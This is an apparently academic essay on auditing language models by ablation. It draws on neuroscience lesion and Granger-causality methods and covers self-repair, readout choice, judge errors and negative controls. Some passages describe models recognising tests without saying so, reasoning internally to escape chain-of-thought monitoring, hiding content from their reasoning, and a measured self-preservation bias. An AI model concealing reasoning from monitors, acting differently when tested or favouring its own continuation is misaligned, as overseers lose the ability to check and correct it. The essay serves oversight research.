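Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single and combined lesions in a network small enough to examine closely. They used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a 19-neuron network that played the arcade game Space Invaders. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human. They silenced each neuron and cut each connection one at a time, then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders of removal. The weights stayed fixed throughout, so the network could not relearn.

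In the single lesions, silencing neuron 0 had almost no effect. Yet cutting the neuron's connection to itself did more harm than cutting any other connection, even though silencing the neuron also removes that connection. By Shapley value, neuron 0 was the most important neuron. A connection to it from one of the inputs also had a large negative Shapley value, although cutting that connection alone had made little difference.

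Neuron 0 makes the player do nothing. The input excites it, and the loop lets it suppress its own activity. Without the loop, neuron 0 overrides the other actions and the player freezes. Also cutting the input connection removes the excitation, and the network plays normally again. Neuroscientists call this a paradoxical lesion effect. They first saw it in cats, where a second brain lesion could partly or completely reverse the harm from the first.

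Fakhar and Hilgetag also measured how much each single lesion changed the functional connectivity between neurons. The lesions that changed it most tended to lower the score most, which seemed to confirm the ranking from single lesions. The Shapley values showed no such relationship with the changes in connectivity. Two measurements can therefore agree because they come from the same single lesions and miss the same interactions.

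Whether single lesions give biased results, as they conclude, depends on the question. Silencing neuron 0 leaves the intact network's score almost unchanged, and an auditor who wants to know whether the neuron is necessary needs that result. A Shapley value measures something else, the neuron's average contribution across many damaged networks, most of which would never occur in normal use. In this study, the values were most useful for helping the researchers decide where to look for a mechanism.

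### Self-repair in language models

Some backups in language models do little until an ablation removes the component that normally does the job. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang and colleagues (2022) found several, which they called backup name movers, in the GPT-2 circuit for choosing the right name. The circuit's name movers are attention heads that copy the name to the output. When the researchers ablated them, other heads that did not normally copy the name began to do so.

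McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for the same behaviour in whole layers of a model with 7 billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport a person played, and measured how much each layer directly added to the score of the model's preferred next word. They then replaced one layer's output with that layer's output on other prompts and measured the later layers' contributions again.

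"The Hydra Effect" is named for its finding that after an attention layer is ablated, a later attention layer often contributes more. Some late MLP layers that normally lowered the preferred word's score also lowered it less after the ablation. In the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. Wang and colleagues had suspected that backups came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. But the model in "The Hydra Effect" was trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the only cause.

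Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads, ordinary text and several families of models. They measured self-repair on the score of the correct next word:

Self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the head's contribution, so the model did better without the head.

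Some of this repair is a side effect of how the model rescales its activations. Just before producing its scores, a model divides its activations by a measure of their size. Removing a head often makes that size smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the correct word has a score of 15, of which the head contributes 0.5, and that removing the head makes the remaining contributions 2% larger. The new score is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, a fall of 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other part of the model has compensated for the head. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that this effect accounts for 30% of self-repair. An auditor can remove this effect by holding the divisor at its original value.

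They are fairly optimistic about research on circuits, because a few components matter so much that partial self-repair won't hide them. An auditor who wants to rule out reliance on a component is in a weaker position, because the evidence would be a small effect from ablating it, and self-repair can produce that result even when the model relies on the component heavily.

More recent work shows that later layers also counteract earlier ones without any ablation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied seven model families and found that in five of them, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had added. The cosine between the two additions averaged about −0.2, so if both are the same size, the later one removes about a fifth of the earlier one. When the researchers changed the strength of a layer's addition, the next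 layer adjusted its correction.

In one model, the pattern was absent 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%, so the model learned it. GPT-2 was one of the two model families without the pattern. Much of the early evidence on ablation comes from GPT-2, so that evidence may be a poor guide to how strongly the next layer reacts in newer models.

### Four causes of the same null result

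Cancellation makes self-repair harder to interpret. If a later layer was already cancelling a head's contribution, removing the head also ends the cancellation, so the output hardly changes even though nothing has replaced the head. McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with two toy models, and the table below adds two more. A is normally 1, the intact score is always 1, and removing a part sets that part's output to 0.

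| System | Score | Value of B | Remove A | Remove A, hold B at its normal value | Remove B | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is unused | B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B are redundant | Larger of A and B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B repairs the loss of A | A + B | 1 − A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B cancels A | 1 + A + B | −A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Removing A gives the same result in all four systems. In the redundant system, training has produced two parts that both do the job all the time, and B does not change when A is removed. In the system with self-repair, B is normally inactive and becomes active in the same run as the ablation. An auditor who records B before and after the ablation will detect self-repair but not redundancy.

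Holding B at its normal value blocks self-repair and reveals A's contribution. But it also produces an effect in the system where B cancels A, even though A has no net effect on the intact model's score. Removing both parts can also give a misleading result, because the score falls to 0 even when A is unused. To show that B is a backup for A, the auditor must also remove B alone and find that this lowers the score less than removing both does.

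The same attention head can be a backup on one task and a primary component on another. Rushing and Nanda report that GPT-2's backup name movers copy names in some other texts without any ablation. A search for backups must therefore use the inputs named in the auditor's claim.

### Removing written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, that text is also an input the auditor can remove. If the model still answers correctly, this may be another OR case, in which the model uses the written reasoning when it is present and works out the answer internally when it is not. A correct answer after removal therefore doesn't show that the model doesn't normally use its written reasoning.

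Models are getting better at the internal route. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests new models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that help people oversee AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they expected.

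One of the institute's tests measures how hard a maths problem a model can solve without writing any steps. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for the earlier models tested was an estimated 6 minutes. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links this ability to the first stage of training, finding that models that predict text better can also do more reasoning without writing it down.

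On a 20-minute problem, removing the written steps would probably lower an earlier model's accuracy but might not affect GPT-6 Astra's. If GPT-6 Astra's accuracy didn't change, that would show only that it can manage without the steps; it may still use them when they are present. As models improve, such null results should become more common and be weaker evidence of how a model normally reaches its answers.

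Changing the reasoning is more informative than removing it. Suppose a model is right 95% of the time with or without its written steps. The auditor changes one intermediate result from 102 to 112 and lets the model continue. If the final answer follows from the false number in 60% of runs, the model used the written step in those runs. In the other 40%, the model may not have used the step, or it may have processed the step and corrected the error.

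The same problem affects remarks about being tested, because a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. AISI also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when explicitly told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The finding doesn't show how often models do this in ordinary use, but it is another reason not to assume that a model didn't think something just because its reasoning doesn't mention it.

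Prompts can contain backups as well. A prompt might mention an exercise, use an obviously invented company name and refer to files in a folder called "sandbox". Deleting any one of these cues could leave the refusal rate unchanged because the other two still reveal the test. The auditor should also delete all three together, while keeping the stakes and the task the same.

### Searching when there are too many combinations

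Fakhar and Hilgetag's network of 19 neurons has 524,288 possible combinations of silenced neurons. A model with 1,000 components has 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million groups of three. Testing every pair would take a lot of computation, and it would still miss cases where any one of three parts can produce a behaviour, because removing two of them would leave the behaviour unchanged.

Self-repair is the easier kind of backup to find. The auditor ablates the suspected part and lists the later components whose contributions change most. This list may be short. In McGrath and colleagues' examples, ablating one attention layer greatly increased the contribution of one later attention layer and left the others almost unchanged. The auditor can then ablate each listed component, both alone and together with the original part. Because the responses vary between prompts, the auditor should make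 the list from individual prompts and not only from an average.

Redundant parts don't respond to the ablation, so finding them takes a different search. The auditor can look for other parts of the model that carry the same information, for example by deriving a "this is a test" direction at every layer, and then ablate the whole group. This corresponds to grouping redundant signals in a Granger analysis. The group can still be too small, as the ten name features in GPT-2 were.

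If ablating a large group removes the behaviour, the auditor can narrow the group down by restoring parts instead of removing them. Suppose the group has 64 parts, and any one of several would be enough to produce the behaviour. Removing half the group might change nothing, because the other half may contain a backup. But if the auditor ablates all 64 and then restores half, the behaviour returns only if that half contains a sufficient part. If it doesn't return, the auditor tries the other half.

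Six rounds of halving reduce 64 candidates to one. The auditor then keeps that part ablated, restores the other 63 and checks whether the behaviour comes back. If it does, there is another backup, and the auditor repeats the search. If at some stage neither half restores the behaviour, the model needs parts from both halves together, as in the AND case.

Removing components in random orders, as Fakhar and Hilgetag did, is useful when the auditor has no good list of candidates. It gives only estimates, though, and interactions take more computation to estimate than single values. Fakhar and Hilgetag used only 100 orders for their analysis of pairs and chose a somewhat arbitrary threshold for which interactions to examine. They acknowledge that the threshold affected how many paradoxical effects they found.

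Ablating many parts at once can also damage the model generally, so the earlier checks for specificity are especially important here. A group ablation that has no effect isn't conclusive either, because the group may contain parts with opposing effects, as neuron 0's input and loop had.

Before reporting that a behaviour does not rely on a part, an auditor must search for both self-repair and redundancy on the inputs named in the claim. The auditor must ablate the part together with its most likely backups, ablate the backups alone, and restore the part while the backups remain ablated. The auditor must also report which combinations they tested and the smallest change they could have detected. If they ablated only the one part, the result can support at most the claim that the part was not necessary on those inputs, and they must not report that the model did not use it.

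## Checking that the readout does not distort the effect

Auditors measure an ablation's effect with a number, such as a refusal rate, and how they obtain it can create a false effect or hide a real one. Neuroscientists who applied Granger causality to brain scans had a severe form of this problem, because their scanners recorded blood oxygenation rather than neural activity.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood flow and oxygen that follow neural activity. The response typically peaks 4–6 seconds later (Novelli, Barnett and colleagues, 2025, *Minimum‐Phase Property of the Hemodynamic Response Function*), and its shape varies between regions. Suppose region A drives region B with a delay of 0.1 seconds, and the blood response peaks after 6 seconds in A but 4 seconds in B. If A becomes active at time 0, its blood signal peaks at 6 seconds and B's peaks at 4.1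 seconds. B then seems to lead A by almost two seconds, although it follows A.

### A test on rats with a known seizure origin

David, Guillemain and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice in *Identifying Neural Drivers with Functional MRI* (2008). They studied a strain of rats that, at rest, have seizures of about 20 seconds roughly once a minute. Earlier recordings had shown that the seizures begin in S1BF, a facial area of the touch cortex. The researchers scanned six rats, implanted electrodes in five others, and compared S1BF with two deeper structures, the thalamus and the striatum.

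The electrode recordings confirmed that the seizures originated in S1BF. On average, spikes peaked there 5.5 milliseconds before they peaked in the thalamus and 10 milliseconds before they peaked in the striatum, and four of the five rats showed this order. A measure of directed coupling other than Granger causality also identified S1BF as the driver of both regions.

The researchers then applied Granger causality to the scans, first directly and then after deconvolution. Deconvolution means estimating each region's blood response and working back to the neural activity that would have produced the recorded signal. The table shows the Granger value in the stronger direction minus the value in the other.

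| Pair of regions | Raw scanner signal | After deconvolution | Electrodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1BF and striatum | Striatum drives S1BF (0.047) | S1BF drives striatum (0.017) | S1BF drives striatum |
| S1BF and thalamus | No direction (0.000) | S1BF drives thalamus (0.032) | S1BF drives thalamus |
| Striatum and thalamus | Striatum drives thalamus (0.011) | Striatum drives thalamus (0.010) | No consistent direction |

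In the raw signal, the striatum appeared to be the source of the seizures. The blood response in S1BF was abnormally slow, lasting 21 seconds at half its height, compared with 8.5 seconds in the striatum and 7 in the thalamus. Deconvolution corrected this error but left a link from striatum to thalamus that the electrode recordings did not confirm. Dynamic causal modelling, which includes the blood response in its equations, also favoured S1BF as the source for the group. But in two of the six rats, the single best model had the striatum as the source, though in one of them the margin was not significant.

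This is good evidence because the electrodes provided a check that did not depend on blood flow, but it may not carry over to other brain activity. The scanner took one image every 3 seconds, far too slow to detect delays of 5 or 10 milliseconds. Dynamic causal modelling estimated a delay of about 1.5 seconds, which matches the time these seizures take to spread from S1BF. The analysis therefore probably succeeded because seizures spread slowly, whereas most signals between brain regions travel much faster.

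### Distortions that an analyst can undo

Seth, Chorley and Barnett (2013) responded to the general worry about blood flow by showing, in theory and in simulations, that Granger inferences remain valid despite many differences in the blood response, including differences in the time to its peak. A Granger test compares predictions, not the timing of peaks, so a later peak need not change the result, although the example of regions A and B seems to suggest otherwise. If an analyst could calculate the neural activity up to any moment from the blood signal up to that moment, the two would contain the same information, and the test would give the same result with either.

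A simple blood response shows how this is possible:

blood(t) = neural(t) + 0.5 × neural(t−1)

An analyst who knows the previous neural value can recover the current one by subtracting half the previous value from the blood signal, and can repeat this at every step. But if blood(t) = neural(t−2), the recording does not yet contain the latest two neural values, so no calculation can recover them from it. For region A, it therefore matters whether the blood signal starts to rise at once and peaks late, or stays flat for the first two seconds.

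Engineers call a filter "minimum-phase" if it is stable and another stable calculation can undo it using only past and present values. Novelli and colleagues examined three realistic models of the blood response and found that each was minimum-phase over a wide range of plausible settings. The exceptions were responses with an initial dip, and neuroscientists still disagree about whether that dip exists. A delayed onset would also break the condition. In one popular model, the condition requires one parameter to exceed 1.27. The model's original paper gave the parameter's average as 1, but Novelli and colleagues corrected a calculation error and got 1.28. They don't expect the narrow margin to matter much, because the response looks almost the same at either value.

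Even a minimum-phase response protects only the test of whether an influence exists, and it can still change the size of the Granger value. Barnett and Seth also show in *Detectability of Granger causality for subsampled continuous-time neurophysiological processes* that the protection fails for predictions more than one step ahead.

The brain's blood vessels can also create a pattern that an analyst could mistake for a flow of information. *BOLD Granger Causality Reflects Vascular Anatomy* (Webb, Ferguson and colleagues, 2013) mapped Granger causality in scans from seven tasks. The apparent sources lay where arteries supply the brain, and the apparent targets lay near large veins.

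### Slow sampling and measurement noise

The theoretical defence assumes frequent and clean recordings. In the earlier example with a Granger value of 0.69, an unpredictable signal X affects Y one step later. If Y does not depend on its own past and the analyst keeps only every second sample, the Granger value falls to zero, because the value of X that drives each remaining value of Y has been discarded. Barnett and Seth calculate that real influences become exponentially harder to detect as the sampling interval grows beyond the delay between cause and effect.

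Slow sampling can also make an influence appear to run in the wrong direction. *Variational Bayesian causal connectivity analysis for fMRI* reports that its method, which models the blood response, could still make this error with sparsely sampled data. In *Increasing fMRI Sampling Rate Improves Granger Causality Estimates*, Lin, Ahveninen and colleagues (2014) got significantly better estimates when they scanned once every 100 milliseconds instead of once every 2 seconds.

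Sampling faster does not always help. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of sampling artifacts on the Granger causality analysis for topology extraction*, simulated two neurons with a connection in one direction only. As they lengthened the sampling interval, the Granger value for the real connection rose and fell, almost vanishing about every 2 milliseconds. As they shortened the interval towards zero, the value also shrank towards zero. An analyst who tried only one interval might have missed the connection.

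Measurement noise weakens real influences and can create false ones. Suppose that X changes slowly and Y follows it:

X(t) = 0.9X(t−1) + noise of variance 0.19

Y(t) = X(t−1) + noise of variance 1

With exact recordings, the Granger value is 0.36 from X to Y and zero from Y to X. If the recording of X contains noise of variance 1, the first value falls to 0.13 and the second rises to 0.02, even though Y still has no influence on X. The second value rises because Y's past contains information about earlier values of X, which partly makes up for the noisy recording and so improves the prediction of X.

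Friston and colleagues found both errors when they simulated two regions with a one-way connection. They add that the noise needed to produce these errors is large compared with the noise in typical electrode recordings, so the problem mainly concerns noisier data. They propose dynamic causal modelling, which estimates measurement noise separately from fluctuations in neural activity.

Researchers often want to know how a Granger value changes between two conditions, or between patients and healthy people, as Wen, Rangarajan and Ding (2013) point out in *Is Granger Causality a Viable Technique for Analyzing fMRI Data?* A distortion that was the same on both sides of the comparison would do less harm, but it may not be the same. In the rats, the blood response was abnormally slow in the region where the seizures began.

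### Probability, loss and logit difference

An ablation-based audit also compares two conditions, and the auditor can choose among several readouts.

| Readout | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Probability | How likely the model is to give a particular answer |
| Logit difference | The gap between the model's raw scores (logits) for two answers, before it converts them into probabilities |
| Loss | The negative logarithm of the probability of the expected answer |
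| Refusal rate | The share of replies that count as refusals |
| Judge's score | The rating that another AI model gives each reply |

If refusing and complying are the only possible answers, and d is the logit difference between them, then:

Probability of refusing = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

The next table shows two ablations that each lower d by 4, one from 10 to 6 and the other from 2 to −2.

| Logit difference | Probability of refusing | Loss | Times the model complies per million requests |
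|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 45 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 | 2,473 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 119,000 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 2.13 | 881,000 |

The two effects are the same size when measured by logit difference, but when measured by probability, the first is negligible and the second is very large. For a single request, the auditor could convert either readout into the other, much as an analyst can undo a minimum-phase blood response. The auditor loses the information needed for this conversion by rounding the probabilities or only counting refusals.

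Logit difference is the better readout for testing whether a part contributes to refusal, because it shows the contribution even when the probability of refusal is close to 1. To predict what users will see, probability is better. A fall in the probability of refusal from 0.99995 to 0.9975 still matters, because it makes compliance more than 50 times as common. An auditor who tested 300 requests would probably see at most one harmful reply and might conclude that the ablation had no effect.

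In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) showed that the choice of readout can change which parts of a model seem to matter. They tested GPT-2 on a task of choosing the right name, in which two attention heads lower the right name's score. They changed a name in each sentence so that the model would prefer the wrong answer, then restored one head at a time to its original activation. They found both opposing heads when they measured logit difference, but only one when they measured probability.

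This readout missed one head because the right name had an average probability of only 0.03 after the change, so restoring a head could lower it by at most 0.03. A head had to lower it by about 0.027 to count as detected, and the missed head lowered it by 0.022. When the researchers replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of the right name started at 0.0005, and this readout missed both heads.

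Zhang and Nanda also measured which words mattered when a larger GPT-2 model recalled facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. When they corrupted the subject's name with noise, the last word of the name had 1.74 times the effect of the middle words as measured by probability, but only 0.77 times as measured by logit difference, which reversed the order. They recommend logit difference, partly because it is unaffected by components that raise the scores of all names equally. *Beyond Patching (2026)* still calls the change in logit difference between original and altered prompts the canonical measure for this kind of circuit analysis.

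Logit difference can also miss damage to the model, because it compares only two answers. If an ablation makes the model write nonsense, the scores for refusing and complying may both fall sharply while the gap between them stays the same. *Beyond Patching* scores only the first token of a multi-token answer. This works for country names, but it may not separate a refusal from a helpful reply, since both may begin with "I".

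An auditor can use KL divergence to measure how much an ablation changes the probabilities of all possible next words. But KL divergence depends on ratios of probabilities, which can change greatly when a probability is close to zero. *Faithfulness as Information Flow (2026)* reports that a measure based on KL divergence became unstable after reinforcement learning had pushed the probabilities of a model's answers close to one. In such a model, a large value could partly reflect this instability rather than reliance on a shortcut.

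More recent evidence suggests that no formula solves the problem. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared pairs of circuits of equal size that automatic methods had found in language models. They scored each circuit by how closely its output matched the full model's, then checked on new prompts which circuit better reproduced the model's answers. When they replaced all activations outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, the worse circuit scored better in 18.0% of pairs by KL divergence, 17.6% by probability difference and 16.4% by logit difference.

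We should expect some disagreement, because a small change in the scores can flip an answer while a larger one leaves it unchanged. Most of the losses were also small. Still, across three kinds of replacement, all three readouts preferred the worse circuit in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons, and in 144 of these it reproduced the model's answers at least five percentage points less often than the better one. Geng and colleagues attribute these errors to the replaced activations, which change the conditions under which the circuit operates. They selected 100 lasting errors and reversed the wrong preference in 96 by restoring some of the original activations. So even when the readouts agree, a poor choice of replacement value can lead them all to favor the worse circuit.

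### Averages and ratios

An average refusal rate can hide opposite changes, and an average logit difference can be even more misleading. Suppose a model refuses ten requests, each with a logit difference of 1. After an ablation, nine of the differences fall to −1 and one rises to 19. The average is still 1, but the model now complies with nine of the ten requests.

Averaging can also mix different mechanisms. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) looked for the circuit that GPT-2 uses to match verbs with singular or plural subjects. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and the circuits for one group shared almost no connections with those for the other. Averaging over all the templates could therefore give a circuit that the model doesn't use for any of them. An auditor might similarly find that a "this is a test" direction affects refusals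 in multiple-choice questions but not in simulated office work.

The same paper explains why some circuits receive absurd scores on individual prompts. Researchers often divide the effect that a circuit reproduces by the effect in the full model:

Score = effect in the circuit / effect in the full model

If the circuit's effect is 2.08 and the full model's is 2, the score is 104%. If they are 0.10 and 0.02, the score is 500%, although the circuit is off by 0.08 in both cases. Wu, Tonin and Cevher conclude that extremely poor scores often come from dividing by a small effect and not from a defect in the circuit. An auditor's report that an ablation "removed 80% of the effect" of a test cue can mislead in the same way if the cue had hardly any effect, so the original effect should appear next to the percentage.

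### Judges and garbled transcripts

For long replies, auditors usually need a judge, which is another AI model that reads each transcript and decides, for example, whether it contains a refusal. A judge with fixed error rates shrinks an effect but does not create one. If it recognises 95% of refusals and mistakes 5% of other replies for refusals, a true fall of 30 percentage points will look like a fall of 27:

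Measured change = true change × (0.95 − 0.05)

The greater danger is that the ablation changes the judge's error rate. Strong steering can make a model incoherent, and the judge may label garbled text a safe refusal because it offers no useful help with a crime. If the text contains a stray phrase about deleting files or deceiving someone, the judge may instead label it misaligned.

In a made-up test of 100 requests, the intact model refuses 80 and answers 20. After inhibition, it refuses 50, answers 20 and gives garbled replies to 30. The judge has the error rates above, except that it labels 60% of garbled replies as refusals.

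| Method | Before inhibition | After inhibition |
|---|---|---|
| True refusals as a share of all replies | 80% | 50% |
| Judge's refusal rate for all replies | 77% | 66.5% |
| Judge's refusal rate without garbled replies | 77% | 69% |

The judge's labels hide much of the fall in the refusal rate, and excluding the garbled replies hides even more. The true rate of 50% doesn't show exactly how willing the model was to refuse, because the auditor can't tell from the 30 garbled replies whether it would have refused if it had stayed coherent. If every reply had been coherent, the rate could have been anywhere from 50% to 80%, depending on how many of those 30 would have been refusals. Reporting this range shows readers that the test doesn't settle whether inhibition made the model less willing to refuse.

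Excluding garbled replies can also create an apparent effect. Suppose the intact model refuses 45 of 50 long requests and 25 of 50 short ones, or 70% in all. An ablation garbles the replies to 40 of the long requests, 36 of which the intact model refused, and changes nothing else. Of the 60 remaining replies, 34 are refusals, or 57%. The refusal rate appears to have fallen by 13 points, but only because the auditor excluded replies to long requests, which the model refuses more often. If the auditor removes the same 40 requests from the intact model's results, its refusal rate is also 57%, and the apparent effect disappears.

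Even when the requests are matched in this way, the replies left after filtering will include too few refusals if the auditor runs each request many times and the model tends to become incoherent just when it is about to refuse. Auditors who suppress evaluation awareness in models such as Claude therefore need to check how they filter transcripts as carefully as how they score them.

The auditor should give the judge a separate category for incoherent replies and hide from it which transcripts come from the ablated model. The auditor also needs people to label a random sample of transcripts from both the intact and ablated models, to estimate the judge's errors for each model. A sample from the intact model alone can't show that the judge misreads garbled text.

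### The error in a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder can distort an ablation before the auditor measures anything, because it never rebuilds the model's activations perfectly:

Original activation = rebuilt activation + reconstruction error

If the auditor turns off a feature and passes the rebuilt activation to the next layer, the model loses the reconstruction error as well as the feature. Suppose a model refuses 90% of requests normally, 78% when it receives the rebuilt activation with every feature on, and 74% when the auditor also turns off a "this is a test" feature. The refusal rate falls by 16 points in total, but turning off the feature accounts for only 4 of them.

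The auditor can avoid this by adding the reconstruction error back, which amounts to subtracting the feature's contribution from the original activation. With every feature on, the model then behaves exactly as it normally does. But the error may contain part of the concept. If the original activation has a value of 1 along the true "this is a test" direction and the feature accounts for only 0.7 of it, turning the feature off leaves 0.3. That may be enough for the model to still recognise the test, so its refusals could depend on recognising it even if turning the feature off doesn't change them.

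An auditor with access to a model's internals can read every activation exactly at every step, whereas brain scans depend on delayed changes in blood flow and miss what happens between images. But the auditor still has to work out what the activations mean, as in the earlier example of a direction that mixed tests with unethical requests. Deciding whether a long reply is really a refusal also takes judgement. David and colleagues could use electrodes to find where the seizures began, but an auditor can't find out what a direction represents by using a better instrument.

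To attribute a change in a readout to a change in behaviour, an auditor must show the change both in a continuous measure, such as logit difference, and in what the model does. The auditor must also report results for each kind of prompt as well as the average. If a judge scores the replies, the auditor must estimate the judge's errors separately with and without the ablation, report how many replies were garbled, and give the range of results those replies could have produced. An ablation through a sparse autoencoder also requires a comparison run with every feature on. If the effect appears in only one readout and the auditor can't explain why, the auditor must limit the claim to that readout.

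## Testing the method where the answer is known

A careful auditor can still get a wrong answer because of a bug or an assumption that nobody thought to check. Auditors can find out how often this happens by running the same procedure on cases where the right answer is already known. In a negative control, there is no effect, so any effect the procedure finds is a false alarm. In a positive control, the dependence is known to exist, so a procedure that finds nothing has missed it. The crab's pyloric circuit and the rats with a known seizure origin were positive controls for Granger analysis.

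### Surrogate data and time reversal

Users of Granger causality usually make negative controls from their own recordings. They alter the data to destroy any influence between the signals while preserving each signal's own character, then repeat the analysis on these "surrogate data". One method treats each signal as a sum of rhythms, keeps each rhythm's strength and randomises its timing. *Mapping effective connectivity of human amygdala subdivisions with intracranial stimulation* describes doing this 200 times for each session of recordings from electrodes in patients' brains. A Granger value counted as significant only if it exceeded 95% of the surrogate values.

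Surrogate data can also show how large an error is. *Preferential Inhibition of Frontal-to-Parietal Feedback Connectivity*, a study of surgical patients under anaesthesia, used two other measures of directed connectivity that should in theory be zero for surrogate data. Any nonzero value was an estimate of the false influence caused by differences between the two regions' rhythms.

But a surrogate test can show only that signals are not independent, which is a problem for scalp recordings. Each electrode picks up a mixture of many brain sources, so two electrodes may record the same source. Shuffling the data destroys this overlap along with any real influence, so overlap alone can make the original data differ from the surrogates. Pellegrini, Delorme and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying good practices for detecting inter-regional linear functional connectivity from EEG*, simulated scalp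 recordings with one true link among 68 brain regions and compared every pair of regions with 10,000 shuffled versions. Many false links near the true one passed the test. Their measure had no direction, unlike Granger causality, but the same argument applies to both.

Time reversal is a better check for overlap. The analyst runs the Granger analysis on the recordings, then again on the same recordings played backwards. If X drives Y, changes in X come first, so playing the recordings backwards should weaken or reverse the apparent influence. If two electrodes pick up the same source at the same moment, neither comes first, and reversal makes no difference.

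The table shows this test applied to three made-up cases. In the first, X is unpredictable with variance 1, and Y is 0.8 times the previous value of X, plus noise of variance 0.36. In the second, X is an exact recording of a slowly changing source, and Y is a recording of the same source with added noise of variance 1. The third is the earlier example in which an unrecorded signal Z reaches X one step before it reaches Y.

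| Case | X to Y, forwards | Y to X, forwards | X to Y, backwards | Y to X, backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X drives Y | 1.02 | 0 | 0 | 1.02 |
| X and Y record the same source | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Z reaches X before Y | 1.02 | 0 | 0 | 1.02 |

When X and Y record the same source, the cleaner recording helps predict the noisier one, which looks like a one-way influence. Reversing the recordings in time reveals the mistake because the Granger values stay the same. But it can't reveal a hidden common cause that reaches X first, because that gives exactly the same values as a real influence.

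In *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality*, Winkler, Panknin and colleagues (2015) proved that time reversal gives the right direction for linear systems in which the influence runs only one way, if the signals' unpredictable parts are uncorrelated. In their simulations, time reversal almost never produced false influences between mixtures of independent signals, but it did when there was a hidden common cause. That agrees with the false links Parra and colleagues found when they tried time reversal.

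The practical gain from time reversal may be small. In their simulations, Pellegrini and colleagues scored how well each method identified the direction of true links, where 1 is perfect and guessing averages 0.5. For links with delays of 50–200 milliseconds, time-reversed Granger causality scored 0.98 and the ordinary version 0.96. The time-reversed version scored only 0.73 with a delay of 10 milliseconds and 0.56 with 2 milliseconds. Delays in the brain are probably between 2 and 100 milliseconds.

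### Random directions and shuffled changes

For an ablation, the simplest negative control is to ablate a random direction or component. If this lowers the refusal rate as much as ablating the "this is a test" direction does, the auditor has probably measured general damage. The auditor needs enough random ablations to make the comparison informative. If k out of B random ablations have at least as large an effect as the real one, then:

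p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

An auditor needs at least 19 random ablations to reach p = 0.05, even if none of them has as large an effect as the ablation being tested. Anthropic used ten random features as controls in an audit of Claude, and with ten, p can't fall below 0.09.

A random ablation must also change the activations as much as the real one does. Suppose a model's activations have 10,000 dimensions and a length of 100. Their value along a random direction is typically about 100 / √10,000 = 1, but along the "this is a test" direction it might be 10. Setting these values to zero changes the activations by 1 and 10 respectively, so the random ablation could look harmless even if any change of size 10 would stop the model from refusing. Making the two directions equally long doesn't help, because the change depends on the activations' value along each direction. The auditor should instead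 move the activations by 10 along the random direction.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) examined 25 wrong answers from the language model Minerva-7B that it classified as suppressed knowledge. Ablating the direction for the wrong answer corrected 11 of them. Ablating a random direction of equal length corrected none, and so did ablating the direction for an unrelated word. But the real ablation changed 22 of the 25 outputs and the random one only 7, so the random one probably disturbed the model less, which would make it a weaker control. The result is still good evidence that the direction matters, because general damage would be unlikely to produce the right answer 11 times.

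Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, calculated how replacing a block's output with its average would change an image classifier's activations, then shuffled that change among the dimensions. The shuffled change had exactly the same size and entered the model at the same place, but it no longer matched what the block had computed. This is similar to using surrogate data.

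In the smallest version of the classifier, MambaVision, the real and shuffled ablations lowered accuracy by almost the same amount. Averaged over all the blocks, the difference was between −0.044 and +0.016 percentage points. Kousar and Zia also ran the test on two other image models. The real ablation of some blocks lowered accuracy more than the shuffled one did, by up to 4.2 points in one model and 1.0 in the other. These positive controls showed that the test could detect a difference.

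MambaVision's blocks do useful computation as a group, but single ablations missed it. Removing one block lowered accuracy by only about 0.3 points on average, which left little room for a difference. Removing all the blocks of one type did 3.7–8.4 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, and far more than shuffled changes to the same blocks.

An auditor can also add a direction instead of subtracting it, somewhat like time reversal in Granger analysis. If the direction represents recognising a test, adding and subtracting it should have opposite effects, whereas general damage may well look the same both ways. *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) steered a 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model both ways. Suppressing evaluation awareness barely changed the study's measure of self-preservation, while increasing awareness lowered it from 56.7%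 to 39.9%.

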